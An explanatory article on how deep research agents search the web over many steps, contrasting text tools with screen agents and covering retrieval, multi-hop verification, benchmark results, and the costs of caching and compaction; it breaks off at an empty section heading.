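# Deep research agents: multi-step web search and synthesis by language models, and how they differ from agents that operate a screen

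## What a deep research agent is, and the two ways a language model can use the web

A deep research agent is a language model that answers a question by searching the web and reading pages over many steps, then writing a short answer or a longer report with citations. Most people use one as a mode inside a chatbot, where they type a question, wait several minutes and get a document with links to its sources. A screen agent (also called a computer-use agent or GUI agent, after "graphical user interface") receives a picture of the screen and acts by clicking and typing, much as a person would. Both can look things up online, and vendors call both "browsing", which hides the difference.

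### What a model holds and what it has to look up

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token at a time. A token is about three quarters of an English word. Developers train the model on an enormous amount of writing, and what it learns is stored in its parameters, billions of numbers that normally stay fixed after training. The model answers a question using only its parameters and the text that the user or the surrounding software supplies. Its context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once. Google's first research agent had a window of a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, according to *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini* (Citron, 2024). Even that can run short, because a research run may generate hundreds of thousands or even millions of tokens, according to *Deep Research Agents* (Huang,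 Chen and colleagues, 2025).

A language model's parameters are a poor place to store facts that change. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) noted that a model cannot easily expand or revise what it has stored, gives little insight into where a prediction came from, and may hallucinate, meaning that it produces fluent but false statements. One of their test sets included a question about the weather in Volcano, California, which training cannot answer because the weather keeps changing.

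Models can also fail to recall obscure facts, even though those facts may well have been in the training text. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) compared ten models' recall of facts with the popularity of the subjects. Recall tended to rise with popularity, strongly for some kinds of fact and weakly for others. The prose is equally fluent for popular and obscure subjects, so a reader can't tell from it when an answer is less reliable.

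The remedy is to give the model the missing text. Lewis and colleagues named their version retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. They cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. For each question a retriever, the component that ranks documents for a query, picked out a handful, and a generator wrote the answer. In one of their two variants the probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is

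$$p(y|x) \approx \sum_{z} p(z|x)\,p(y|x,z)$$

where $z$ runs over the retrieved passages. The system scores an answer under every passage and weights each score by how well that passage matches the question. With this help a generator of 400 million parameters gave exactly the expected answer to 44.5% of the questions in Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The best 11-billion-parameter model without retrieval reached 36.6%. Replacing the Wikipedia index with another one also updated the system's knowledge.

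The model could still answer from its own memory, however, and gave the correct answer 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved passages contained it. This was an advantage in 2020, but it makes a cited report harder to check, because a sentence may come from the model's memory and not from the source beside it. Retrieval also requires storage and computation at every use, which is why work such as *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) tries to train retrieved knowledge back into a reusable memory.

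RAG of this kind searches once. If a user asks where the architect of a museum's new wing was born, that search will probably return pages about the museum. One of them gives the architect's name, but the birthplace is somewhere else, and the model can't search for it without the name. Answering a multi-hop question like this takes a model that can search, read and search again.

Tool calls provide that ability. A tool is a function, such as `search(query)` or `fetch(address)`, that a developer describes to the model in advance. The model cannot run the function itself, so it writes structured text that names the function and gives its arguments. The harness, which is the program around the model, runs the function and adds the result to the context. The model then makes another call or answers. Zhu and Cai (2026) note in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that because such a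 call states its operation and arguments explicitly, the service receiving it can authenticate the caller, check the arguments and keep a record.

### One checkable fact, or a report

Researchers do not fully agree on how much the term "deep research" covers. Huang and colleagues reserve it for agents that plan, use tools repeatedly and produce a comprehensive output for an open-ended task. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, also include concise answers to objective questions. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research*, distinguish "agentic search", which finds the right source and extracts an answer with little synthesis, from "integrated research", which combines many sources into a structured report. This distinction is useful for separating deep search, the narrower job of finding one hard-to-find, checkable fact,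 from deep research in the full sense, which adds synthesis.

OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), which announced its agent, gives an example of each. The deep search question comes from GAIA, a benchmark of questions with short answers. It asks about the conference proceedings that the journal *Scientific Reports* published in 2012. One article does not mention plasmons (waves of electrons in a metal), and the task is to name the nano-compound it studies. The agent began with a broad search on nanoparticles and the journal's name. It found a conference paper on plasmonic crystals, had trouble with pages that seemed blocked or out of date, and connected the paper to the 2012 spring meeting of the European Materials Research Society. Then it looked for the other papers from that meeting to rule out the plasmonic ones. The published part of the run contains nine searches and ten page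 visits, and OpenAI withheld the rest to protect the answer. Because the answer is the name of one compound, anyone with the answer key can check it in a second.

The other question asks for a market study of ten developed and ten developing countries, covering iPhone and Android adoption, the share of people who want to learn another language, and the change in mobile penetration over ten years. It also asks for advice on where to launch a translation app. GPT-4o, OpenAI's chat model at the time, returned two lists of countries and a few figures, while the research agent filled in a table for all twenty countries.

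In the language column of that table, the figure for the United States is the share of people who regret losing a foreign language, the figure for Germany is the share of Europeans who think everyone should speak one, and the figure for Spain is the share who learned one at school. None of these is the figure the user asked for. Probably no comparable figure exists for all twenty countries, and the agent filled each cell with the closest one it could find. Whether that is acceptable depends on the reader, how clearly the report flags the substitution, and whether the advice at the end relies on it. These questions can't be settled with an answer key, so Shi and colleagues give exact matching as the measure for short answers, but factuality, verified citations, coherence and coverage of key points as the measures for reports.

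Users choose between ordinary search and deep research mostly by how long they are willing to wait. OpenAI recommends ordinary search for quick facts and deep research for questions that need many sources, according to its current help page, *Deep research in ChatGPT*. A hard deep search question fits neither category well, because its answer is only a few words long but finding it can take as many steps as producing a report.

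### The same small job by text and by screen

Suppose someone wants to know whether a museum is open on Sunday.

A model using the text route writes a search call with a query such as "city museum opening hours Sunday". The search engine returns a list of results, each with a title, an address and a snippet, which is a few lines from the page. A snippet may already give the hours, but they may be out of date or come from a listings site that nobody maintains, so a careful agent calls a page reader on the museum's own address. The harness downloads the page, strips out the layout and pictures, and returns plain text, which includes "Tuesday to Sunday, 10 to 5". After these two calls, the model gives the hours and a link to the page.

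In the screen-based approach, the harness sends the model a screenshot of a browser window. The model replies with an action, such as a click at a certain point in the image, and the harness carries it out and takes another screenshot. Finding the hours this way takes seven actions: the agent clicks the address bar, types the query, presses Enter, clicks a result, dismisses a cookie notice, clicks "Visit" and scrolls down until the hours are legible in a screenshot.

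The two routes differ in what passes between the model and the web, and the names of the actions are a poor guide to that difference. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave their model commands to search, click on a link, find text in a page, quote, scroll and go back, but the model received only the text of the current page and "clicked" by giving a link's identification number. A text tool can also use a real browser to load the page while still giving the model only words. Huang and colleagues suspect that the agents of OpenAI, Google and xAI use browsers in this way or a similar one, based on the pages those agents can handle, though the companies have not published the details.

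| | Text tools | Screen |
|---|---|---|
| What the model receives | Snippets and the text of pages | Screenshots, sometimes with an accessibility tree (a text description of the elements on a page, made for screen readers) |
| What it can do | Search, open an address, find a phrase, call any service that offers an interface for programs | Click, type and scroll in almost any program with a window |
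| What it misses | Layout and pictures; often also content that loads only after a click, or that sits behind a login | Whatever is off the screen or hidden; the program's internal state |

For opening hours, the text route is normally the obvious choice, but it fails if the museum puts its hours in a photograph of a poster or in a calendar that appears only after the visitor picks a date. Huang and colleagues name deeply nested content, interactive components and login barriers as the weak points of retrieval through programming interfaces. Driving a browser gets past many of these obstacles, but it is slower, takes more computation and gives a page more ways to go wrong.

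Zhu and Cai describe a trade-off between explicit meaning and reach. A call to `fetch` always means the same thing, while the meaning of a click depends on the window layout, timing, which field is active and whether a notification has just covered the button. But an agent using a mouse and keyboard can operate old or proprietary software that nobody has written an interface for. Some agents use both methods.

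Text tools can change things as well as read them. For example, an agent can buy a ticket with a text call to a booking service that has a programming interface. Deep research products are mostly designed to avoid this. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's deep research uses the read actions of the apps a user has connected, but not the write actions. A screen agent's actions don't divide neatly into reading and writing, because a click can either open a page or submit an order.

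### From a frozen Wikipedia to research modes

The RAG system of 2020 searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia. In December 2021, WebGPT gave OpenAI's GPT-3 access to the live web through Microsoft's Bing search engine, with up to 100 actions per question. Nakano and colleagues trained it on about 6,000 human demonstrations. They also trained a second model on people's preferences between pairs of answers and used it to pick the best of 64 attempts. Judges preferred the chosen answers to the human demonstrators' own 56% of the time. The model started each step with a fresh context and a written summary of the state so far, an early way to work within a small context window.

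Research products came three years later, when Google launched Deep Research in its Gemini chatbot on 11 December 2024. The user approved a plan, and the agent searched repeatedly and returned a report with links. Google says in *Deep Research* that it pioneered the product category, though academic prototypes such as Storm (July 2024) were already automating parts of the work. OpenAI followed on 2 February 2025 with an agent built on a version of its o3 model. It had trained this version on hard browsing tasks by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is adjusted towards what scored well. Runs took 5 to 30 minutes. OpenAI warned that the agent could still invent facts, had trouble telling authoritative sources from rumours and often failed to convey uncertainty. The company already had a separate agent, Operator, for taking actions on the web, and in July 2025 it made a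 visual browser available to deep research.

Imitators arrived quickly. Huang and colleagues list about fifty systems up to August 2025, all but seven of them from that year. Many of the academic ones run on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Deep Research now runs on GPT-5.2* reported that OpenAI moved its agent from o3 and o4-mini to GPT-5.2 in early 2026. By October 2026, ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity all had a research mode, according to TWiT.tv's *ChatGPT vs. Gemini vs. Claude vs. Perplexity* (2026). The open web is now one source among several. Developers who use the version that Haas and Tadepalli (2026) announced in *Deep Research Max* can turn off web access and have the agent search only their own data.

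## Searching and reading over several steps

Finding the museum's opening hours took two tool calls. A question whose facts are scattered over several pages takes more, and nobody can set the number in advance because each search depends on what the last one found. Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026) found in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made about 19 tool calls per question on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of 830 hard-to-find facts with a fixed library of documents. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 made 9 and its smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 made 41.

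### One step of the loop

At each step the model sees the question and everything that has happened so far, and then searches, opens a page, looks for a string in a page, or stops and answers.

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, write this down formally with a set of three actions:

$$A_{\text{search}} = \{\text{web\_search},\ \text{web\_fetch},\ \text{stop}\}$$

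At step $t$ the agent has a history $h_t = (q, o_{1:t}, a_{1:t-1})$, where $q$ is the question, the $a$'s are the actions it has taken and the $o$'s are its observations, meaning whatever the harness has shown it. If it searches, it gets back

$$R_t = \{(\text{title}_i, \text{url}_i, \text{snippet}_i)\}_{i=1}^{k}$$

which is a ranked list of $k$ results. The ranking matters because $k$ is usually small, often five or ten. If the agent fetches an address, it gets the content of that page. When it stops, it gives an answer and the evidence for it. Yu and colleagues use the same three actions for deep research in the full sense, where the output is a report. The formal version leaves out looking for a string, since that only picks out part of a page the agent could read anyway.

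The model's only information about the run is the history $h_t$, so a false lead stays in its input unless the model explicitly discards it. The `stop` action is like any other, and the definition does not prevent the model from choosing it too early.

Most agents alternate tool calls with reasoning. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao et al., 2022) introduced this pattern by expanding the action set from $A$ to $A \cup \mathcal{L}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the space of all text. An action from $\mathcal{L}$, called a "thought", does not affect the outside world or return an observation. It only adds text to the context, such as a note that the last search was unhelpful or that the date is still missing.

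ReAct tested its pattern of alternating thoughts and actions on PaLM-540B, a Google model, with deliberately weak tools. A search returned the first five sentences of a Wikipedia entry or, if there was no such entry, five similar titles. A lookup returned the next sentence containing a given string, and a third action ended the run. On Fever, a set of claims to check, the model got 60.9% right with thoughts and actions, 58.9% with actions alone and 56.3% with reasoning alone. On HotpotQA, whose questions need at least two Wikipedia passages, the model did slightly better with reasoning alone and no tools, getting 29.4% right, compared with 27.4% with thoughts and actions and 25.7% with actions alone.

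Yao and colleagues read 200 of the HotpotQA runs to find out why. When the model only reasoned, made-up facts accounted for 56% of its failures. They found no such failures when the model also used tools, but it sometimes repeated the same thoughts and actions in a loop, and it struggled to recover from an uninformative search. Their best HotpotQA score, 35.1%, came from letting the model fall back on its own knowledge after seven steps without an answer. The scores are now only of historical interest, but agents still combine reasoning with tool use, and they still get stuck.

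### What the tools look like to the model

Li, Huang and Yu (2026), in *RIVO*, print the tool specification they gave to LiteResearcher-4B, a small research model:

| Tool | Arguments | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| `browser.search` | `query` (text), `topn` (a whole number, 10 by default) | The top results, with titles, addresses and summaries |
| `browser.open` | `id` (a link's number or a full address), `cursor`, `loc`, `num_lines`, `view_source`, `source` | The page, or only the part the model asked for |
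| `browser.find` | `pattern` (text), `cursor` | Exact matches of the text in the current page or another one |

The accompanying instructions tell the model that it need not answer immediately. It should think first, then write either a tool call or a final answer of a few words. It must write tool calls in JSON, a standard text format for data, using the exact names in the specification.

Small details of the browsing tools affect how a run goes. `browser.find` matches text exactly, so a search for "17 July 1918" misses a page that has "July 17, 1918". When the model opens a result by its number, it doesn't have to copy a long address, where one wrong character leads to a dead page.

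Hsu and colleagues split searching and reading among three tools. The first fetches up to 1,000 documents and saves the ranking, but shows the model only the first five. The second pages through the saved ranking without a new search, and the third reads one document in blocks of lines. Retrieving more documents therefore doesn't add more text to the context window. The model must also begin each call with a short reason, which makes the trace easier to read.

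### A three-hop question from the first query to the last check

Suppose a user asks in which town the commander of the submarine that sank the RMS Carpathia was born. The three hops are finding the submarine, its commander and his birthplace.

The agent first searches for "RMS Carpathia sunk by submarine". According to the snippets, a German boat, U-55, sank the ship on 17 July 1918. The agent notes both the boat and the date, and the date matters twice in later steps.

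The next query is "SM U-55 commander 1918", where SM is the prefix for ships of the Imperial German Navy. A snippet names Wilhelm Werner, but the agent also opens the article on the submarine and finds that U-55 had three commanders. Werner held the post from 9 June 1916 to 9 August 1918, Alexander Weiss until 14 September and Hans Friedrich until the armistice. The Carpathia sank 23 days before Werner left, so he is the commander the agent is looking for.

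Suppose the agent now searches carelessly for "Werner U-boat commander born". The top result is a German submarine captain called Werner, born in Freiburg im Breisgau. The surname, the profession and the kind of answer all fit. An agent that stopped here would answer "Freiburg" and link to a genuine page that supports that claim.

The same snippet gives his first name, Herbert, and his date of birth, 13 May 1920, so he could not have commanded a submarine in 1918. The agent rules him out, goes back to the last fact it had established and searches for "Wilhelm Werner SM U-55 born". Wilhelm Werner was born on 6 June 1888 in Apolda, in what is now Thuringia.

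Before answering, the agent goes through the question one condition at a time:

| Condition | Wilhelm Werner | Herbert Werner |
|---|---|---|
| Commanded a submarine | U-55 | U-415 and U-953 |
| It sank the Carpathia | Yes, on 17 July 1918 | No, both served in the Second World War |
| He was in command that day | Yes, from June 1916 to August 1918 | No, he was not yet born |
| Birthplace | Apolda | Freiburg im Breisgau |

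The answer is Apolda. The article on U-55 places the sinking off the east coast of Ireland, but according to a British naval intelligence log further down the same article, the boat was operating to the south-west. The agent doesn't need to resolve this discrepancy to answer the question, but it would have needed another source if the user had asked where the wreck lies.

### Why checking each hop pays

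If an agent gets each hop right with probability $p$, and every hop has to be right, it answers an $n$-hop question correctly with probability $p^n$. At 90% per hop, it answers a five-hop question correctly $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$ of the time. If the agent notices every failed hop and retries it once, with the same 90% chance of success, a hop fails only when both attempts fail, which happens 1% of the time. It then answers a five-hop question correctly $0.99^5 \approx 95\%$ of the time.

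An agent is unlikely to notice every failure. If it notices a share $d$ of them and retries once, each hop succeeds with probability $p + (1-p)\,d\,p$. When $d$ is one half, that is 94.5% per hop and about 75% for all five, so even mediocre checking removes a good part of the loss.

The calculation optimistically assumes that hops fail independently and that the second attempt is as good as the first. Herbert Werner also has a birthplace, so an agent that wrongly picks him can still complete the later hops, and only a comparison with the original conditions reveals the error. A retry also tends to repeat the mistake if the agent keeps the same guess.

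Hsu and colleagues compared traces from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which answered 83.1% and 69.8% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly in the same harness. Both models sometimes guessed a candidate from memory or from a loosely related document. In the cases that GPT-5.5 won, it tended to drop a guess that didn't check out and return to the clues in the question, while Opus 4.7 often kept searching around the same weak guess. Hsu and colleagues call Opus 4.7's habit premature branch commitment. It probably doesn't explain the whole 13-point gap, since Opus 4.7 also made less than half as many tool calls.

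### Choosing the next query

Using a whole multi-hop question as a search query works badly, because the question mostly describes things that the relevant pages refer to by name. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) tried this with a standard keyword search engine, and the top 100 results contained 4.7% of the documents needed to answer. When GPT-5 wrote its own queries for the same engine, it found 61.7% of those documents, using about 23 searches per question with five results each, or roughly 116 results in all.

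Queries can also be too narrow, because a long one matches only pages that use the same words. Hsu and colleagues prompt the model to use short keyword searches instead of long rephrasings, to look further down the current ranking before rewriting the query, and to refine a query only with a new clue. In the Carpathia example, the year is such a clue. Without it, a search for "U-55 commander" can just as easily lead to another German U-55, commissioned in November 1939 and sunk ten weeks later.

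When a question describes one thing by several conditions, it usually helps to search for the rarest condition first. One published BrowseComp question asks for a fictional character who sometimes speaks to the audience, is known for his humour, got help from selfless ascetics in his backstory, and had a television show with fewer than 50 episodes between the 1960s and the 1980s. The answer is Plastic Man. OpenRouter's *BrowseComp* (2026) includes a short run on this question, in which the model made two broad searches, found many characters who talk to the audience, and ran out of steps without answering. Very few of the hundreds of characters who talk to the audience were helped by ascetics, so a search on the ascetics would probably have produced a short list, which the agent could have checked against the other conditions.

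The agent can also send several queries at once. *A Survey of LLM-based Deep Search Agents* (Xi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes parallel searches, whose queries the agent fixes in advance, from sequential ones, where each result shapes the next query. Parallel searches can't adapt to unexpected results, while hybrid methods follow several paths and let the agent backtrack. The survey found that developers working with prompts alone often prefer hybrids, while models trained specifically for search tend to handle the branching within a single sequence.

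The question often determines whether searches should run in order or in parallel. The Carpathia hops have to run in order, but a table of mobile phone adoption in twenty countries needs twenty separate lookups, which can run in parallel to save time. Parallel searches also help when a description fits several candidates, because the agent can test two or three of them before settling on one.

### Snippet, full page or summary

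Snippets take few tokens to read, and they are often enough. Chen and colleagues gave their agents the first 512 tokens of each search result. For 86.5% of the questions, at least one of the documents containing the answer had it within those tokens. Adding a tool that opened the full document still raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, from 35.4% to 43.6%, with fewer than two documents opened per question. Qwen3-32B, a weaker open model, improved only from 10.4% to 11.7%, but it hardly used the tool, opening about one document for every four questions.

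A reasonable rule is to use snippets to choose which pages to read, and full pages for anything that goes into the answer. In the Carpathia example, the right commander's name appeared in a snippet, but only the full article had the dates that ruled out the other two.

Full pages are long, though. The BrowseComp-Plus documents average 5,179 words, or about 6,900 tokens, so twenty of them would take up nearly 140,000 tokens. Some harnesses therefore send the page and the current question to a second, cheaper model, and pass only its summary to the agent. The second model may keep only what it was asked about. Asked who commanded U-55, it might well return "Wilhelm Werner", who held the post for most of the war, and leave out his two successors and all the dates. That answer is right here, but it would be wrong for a ship sunk in late August 1918, and the agent would have nothing to check it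 against. Reading the raw page in blocks, as in the tools of Hsu and colleagues, keeps the exact wording but takes more calls.

### When to stop

The agent should stop when it has a source for every condition in the question, but in practice a limit in the harness often determines when it stops. Hsu and colleagues give each question 300 seconds. After 210 seconds, their harness blocks all tools and prompts the model to answer from what it has.

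On 100 questions, an agent using GPT-5.4 got 82% right with a limit of 300 seconds per question, at a total cost of $21.70. A cap of 100 steps gave 76% for $24.90, and a limit of one hour per question gave 83% for $26.30. The extra 55 minutes yielded only one more correct answer, which is essentially no improvement. An agent that hasn't found the answer in five minutes is probably stuck.

A limit can't distinguish an agent that is stuck from one that is a search away from the answer. RIVO, the controller that Li and colleagues built, tries to. At each checkpoint it has the model draft a provisional answer $y_1, \ldots, y_m$ and averages the probabilities that the model gave to its own tokens:

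$$C_t = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p(y_i \mid X_t, I, y_{<i})$$

Here $X_t$ is the run so far and $I$ is a fixed prompt that asks for the answer. If $C_t$ is above 0.95, the agent stops. Otherwise the controller checks the model's attention, the weights that determine how strongly it draws on each part of its context. If attention has become more concentrated since the first search, the controller prompts the model to treat its answer as an unverified hypothesis and look for contradictions. If attention is still spread out and new evidence receives less of it than old evidence, the controller redirects the search. In all other cases the agent continues, unless a small helper model recommends a change of direction.

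With RIVO, LiteResearcher-4B rose from 53.5% to 59.3% on 359 test questions. Without the verification step it reached 54.3%, so most of the gain depends on that step. The gains were smaller on BrowseComp-Plus, at 3.9 points for this model and 2.3 for a second one. The reported threshold settings are the ones that scored best on what appear to be the same 359 questions, which inflates the 5.8-point gain.

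Users of commercial models usually can't see the model's attention and have to rely on its stated confidence, which works for some models but fails badly for others. In tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4.1 with keyword search was right 14.6% of the time, and its calibration error, the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 69 points. "Stop when you are sure" is therefore a bad instruction for a model like GPT-4.1. GPT-5's calibration error was 13.5 points.

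### What the search engine contributes

The agent can only read what the search engine returns. To measure how much this matters, researchers have to change the engine and keep the model the same, which is difficult on the live web because pages and rankings change. Chen and colleagues built BrowseComp-Plus to make this comparison on a fixed set of documents. They started from the questions in OpenAI's BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts, and had 14 students spend over 400 hours checking that saved pages supported each answer. They then added misleading pages on related subjects. BrowseComp-Plus has 830 questions and 100,195 documents, which stay the same for every test.

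Chen and colleagues compared two main kinds of retriever. BM25 is a keyword method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query. A dense retriever, here Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding-8B, turns the query and each document into lists of numbers and ranks documents by how close the lists are, so it can match a page that uses different words. Switching from BM25 to the dense retriever raised GPT-5's accuracy from 55.9% to 70.1% and slightly reduced its number of searches. Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose from 15.5% to 36.1%. GPT-4.1 answered 35.4% of questions correctly when it had to search with the better retriever and 93.5% when it was given all the supporting documents, so nearly all of its difficulty lay in finding them.

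*AgentIR* (2026) later also found large differences between retrievers when using Tongyi DeepResearch, Alibaba's research agent. The agent scored 45.5% with Agentic-R, a retriever trained for agents, and 54.4% with a general dense retriever plus a language model that re-sorted its top 20 results. It scored 68.1% with AgentIR's own retriever, which uses the agent's reasoning as well as its query.

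It is tempting to conclude that keyword search is obsolete, but Hsu and colleagues showed that the earlier tests had used it badly. BM25 scores a document $d$ for a query $Q$ roughly as

$$\sum_{w \in Q} \text{idf}(w)\cdot\frac{f(w,d)}{f(w,d) + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)}$$

where $f(w,d)$ counts how often the word $w$ occurs in the document, $\text{idf}(w)$ is larger for rarer words, $|d|$ is the document's length and $L$ is the average length. The parameter $k_1$ sets how much repeated occurrences count, and $b$ sets how strongly the formula penalises long documents. With the usual $k_1 = 0.9$, a page of average length that mentions a word ten times scores only 1.7 times as much on that word as a page that mentions it once. With $k_1 = 25$ it scores 7.4 times as much. In a long document a single mention is often incidental, so the higher setting makes more sense there.

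On a sample of 100 questions with GPT-5.4, changing $k_1$ from 0.9 to 25 and $b$ from 0.4 to 1 raised accuracy from 64% to 82%. On the full test, GPT-5 with the new settings and the new tools reached 74.6%, compared with 58.3% for earlier GPT-5 runs with BM25 and 73.0% for those with the dense retriever, all graded by the same judge. The cost of the full test fell from about $400 to $95.

This means that a good part of the gap in 2025 came from poor settings and short result lists, but it doesn't establish that keyword search is as good as dense retrieval. Hsu and colleagues chose the settings using 100 questions from the test itself, and they didn't run the dense retriever with their improved tools, which might have helped it as much. In a separate comparison with GPT-5.4, returning 1,000 results instead of 5 raised the share of needed documents that appeared in the results from 70.5% to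 95.8%. The share that the agent looked at never rose above about 75%, because it never scrolled down to the others the engine had found.

A fixed library can't show how commercial search services compare on the live web. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models and search services through one interface, tested four of them on BrowseComp questions in August 2026. It kept the model the same and allowed 1, 5 or 25 turns:

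| Model | Search provider | 1 turn | 5 turns | 25 turns | Cost per question at 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Perplexity | 35.8% | 66.5% | 89.0% | $0.99 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Parallel | 30.8% | 57.8% | 86.3% | $1.68 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Exa | 29.4% | 52.5% | 82.2% | $1.29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Perplexity | 46.3% | 65.2% | 82.4% | $0.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Parallel | 43.7% | 60.2% | 77.9% | $1.07 |
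| GPT-5.6 Sol | Exa | 46.7% | 60.1% | 77.8% | $0.54 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 41.8% | 59.0% | 77.8% | $0.68 |

The number of turns matters far more than the provider. Going from 1 turn to 25 added more than 50 points to Claude Opus 5's score with every provider, while the best and worst providers were about 7 points apart at 25 turns. When the harness ran one search before the model started and allowed no others, as in the original RAG, Opus 5 got 11% or 12% right, though at a lower reasoning setting.

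The search provider seems to matter more for weaker models. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, scored 74.0% with Perplexity and 56.0% with Parallel at 25 turns. Perhaps weak models can't make up for poor results by rewriting their queries, as strong models can.

The smaller differences in the table are less reliable because the rows cover different numbers of questions. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1,241 with Exa at 25 turns but only 99 with OpenAI's own search, so the figure for OpenAI's search could easily be eight points off in either direction. OpenRouter also has a commercial interest in showing that more searching helps, but the effect of extra turns is far too large to be explained by that interest.

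The models in this test received only excerpts and could not open a page. That probably favours providers that return long, well-chosen excerpts, and the difference between providers might be smaller for an agent with its own page reader.

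## Keeping a long investigation within budget

Extra turns improve an agent's answers, but the twenty-fifth turn costs much more than the first. A language model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness resends the whole run so far at every step. If a run gets long enough, it no longer fits in the context window.

Models also become less reliable before the context window is full. In GraphWalks, a test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the context is filled with a network of linked codes, and the model must follow the links outward from a starting point. Opus 4.8 scored 85.9% on networks of about 256,000 tokens and 68.1% on networks of a million. A research agent has a similar task when it looks for one date among forty pages it read earlier, though the drop may be smaller there.

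### What fifty steps cost

Take a run of 50 steps in which each step adds 4,000 tokens, made up of the model's reasoning, its tool call and whatever the tool returns. The first call reads 4,000 tokens, the second 8,000 and the last 200,000. If each of $n$ steps adds $s$ tokens, the model reads

$$s + 2s + \dots + ns = s\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens in total. Here that is 4,000 × 1,275, or 5.1 million tokens, although the context never holds more than 200,000. At $5 per million input tokens, the price of Claude Opus 5, the run costs $25.50. Doubling it to 100 steps roughly quadruples the bill, to $101.

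Caching removes most of this cost. The provider stores the processed form of the start of a prompt and charges less for that part when the next call begins with the same text. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, storing text costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and reading it back costs a tenth of the normal price on Opus 5 and a twentieth on the newer Opus 5.5. In the 50-step run, the model stores 200,000 tokens once and reads 4.9 million from the cache. On Opus 5, this costs $1.25 plus $2.45, or $3.70.

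Compaction shortens the context itself. Suppose the harness steps in once, after step 25, and replaces the 100,000 tokens so far with a 4,000-token summary. The model then reads 2.8 million tokens over the whole run, including the call that writes the summary. The table gives the cost of the same run on three models:

| Model | Price per million tokens: input, cache write, cache read | Neither remedy | Compaction only | Caching only | Both |
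|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $5, $6.25, $0.50 | $25.50 | $14.10 | $3.70 | $2.67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4, $5, $0.20 | $20.40 | $11.28 | $1.98 | $1.62 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8, $10, $0.20 | $40.80 | $22.56 | $2.98 | $2.72 |

The Fable 5.2 prices come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, except for the cache write price, which assumes the usual 1.25 multiplier. Compaction cuts the cost of an uncached run by 45%, but it cuts the cost of a cached run by only 28% on Opus 5, 18% on Opus 5.5 and 9% on Fable 5.2. With cache reads this cheap, the main reasons to compact are to fit within the context window and to keep the model reliable.

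The table leaves out two smaller costs, the model's output and its searches. At 500 tokens per step, the output costs $0.50 on Opus 5.5, and 50 searches at Anthropic's price of $10 per thousand cost another $0.50. Together they raise the cached bill from $1.98 to $2.98. The cache also expires after five minutes unless the developer pays more for an hour. If a slow tool delays step 50 until the cache has expired, the harness has to store all 200,000 tokens again, which costs $1.

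A steady 4,000 tokens per step is also optimistic. Anthropic estimates that an average web page is about 2,500 tokens and a research paper PDF is about 125,000. If the agent opens such a paper at step 5, the model reads it 46 times by the end of the run, which adds 5.75 million tokens, more than the rest of the run combined. Even with caching, the paper adds about $1.75 on Opus 5.5. The page reader should therefore limit how much it returns, and Anthropic's has a setting for this.

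### Discarding old results

Tool results make up most of the context in a research run, and the agent needs few of them again. The simplest way to save space is to delete the older ones. When the context passes a threshold, the harness replaces them with a short marker and keeps the question, the model's reasoning and the latest results. This takes no extra model call, but the agent loses anything it didn't write down and has to fetch a page again if it turns out to matter.

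Suppose the harness clears the context when it reaches 72,000 tokens and allows up to 1,000 steps. If each step adds 4,000 tokens, this happens about every 18 steps, and the model reads about 38 million tokens over 1,000 steps. Without clearing, the model would read 2 billion tokens, and the context would grow to 4 million, four times the window of Anthropic's current models. Models with smaller windows depend on such methods even more. The StepFun Team's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open model with a 128,000-token window that scored 69.0% on BrowseComp with context management.

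When the provider caches the prompt, it is cheaper to let results pile up and clear many at once than to delete a little at every step, because the cache covers only the unchanged beginning of the prompt. Suppose a harness keeps only the ten latest results. Each removal changes the text in front of those ten, so the provider has to store all 40,000 tokens again, which costs $0.20 per step on Opus 5.5. In the run that deleted nothing, even the last and most expensive step costs about $0.06.

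### Compaction and what a summary loses

In compaction, the harness prompts the model to summarise the run when the context reaches a set length. It then starts a fresh context with the original instructions and the summary. This uses one model call that reads the full context, plus the tokens of the summary.

A correct summary can still leave out something the agent needs. In the search for the birthplace of the Carpathia's attacker, a summary might read "U-55 sank the ship; commander Wilhelm Werner; birthplace still missing". This omits that the agent has already ruled out Herbert Werner of Freiburg. The next search may well return him as the top result again, and the agent will no longer have the dates that excluded him. A better summary lists the facts with their sources, the rejected candidates with the reason for each, and the next thing to look for. The harness should copy the user's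 question word for word, since a paraphrase can change what the agent is looking for.

Developers have to choose when to compact. Compacting early keeps each call short but produces more summaries, each of which may drop something that later summaries can't restore. In the BrowseComp tests in its February *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic compacted at 50,000 tokens, while its May tests of Opus 4.8 used 200,000.

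### Notes outside the context, and shorter readings

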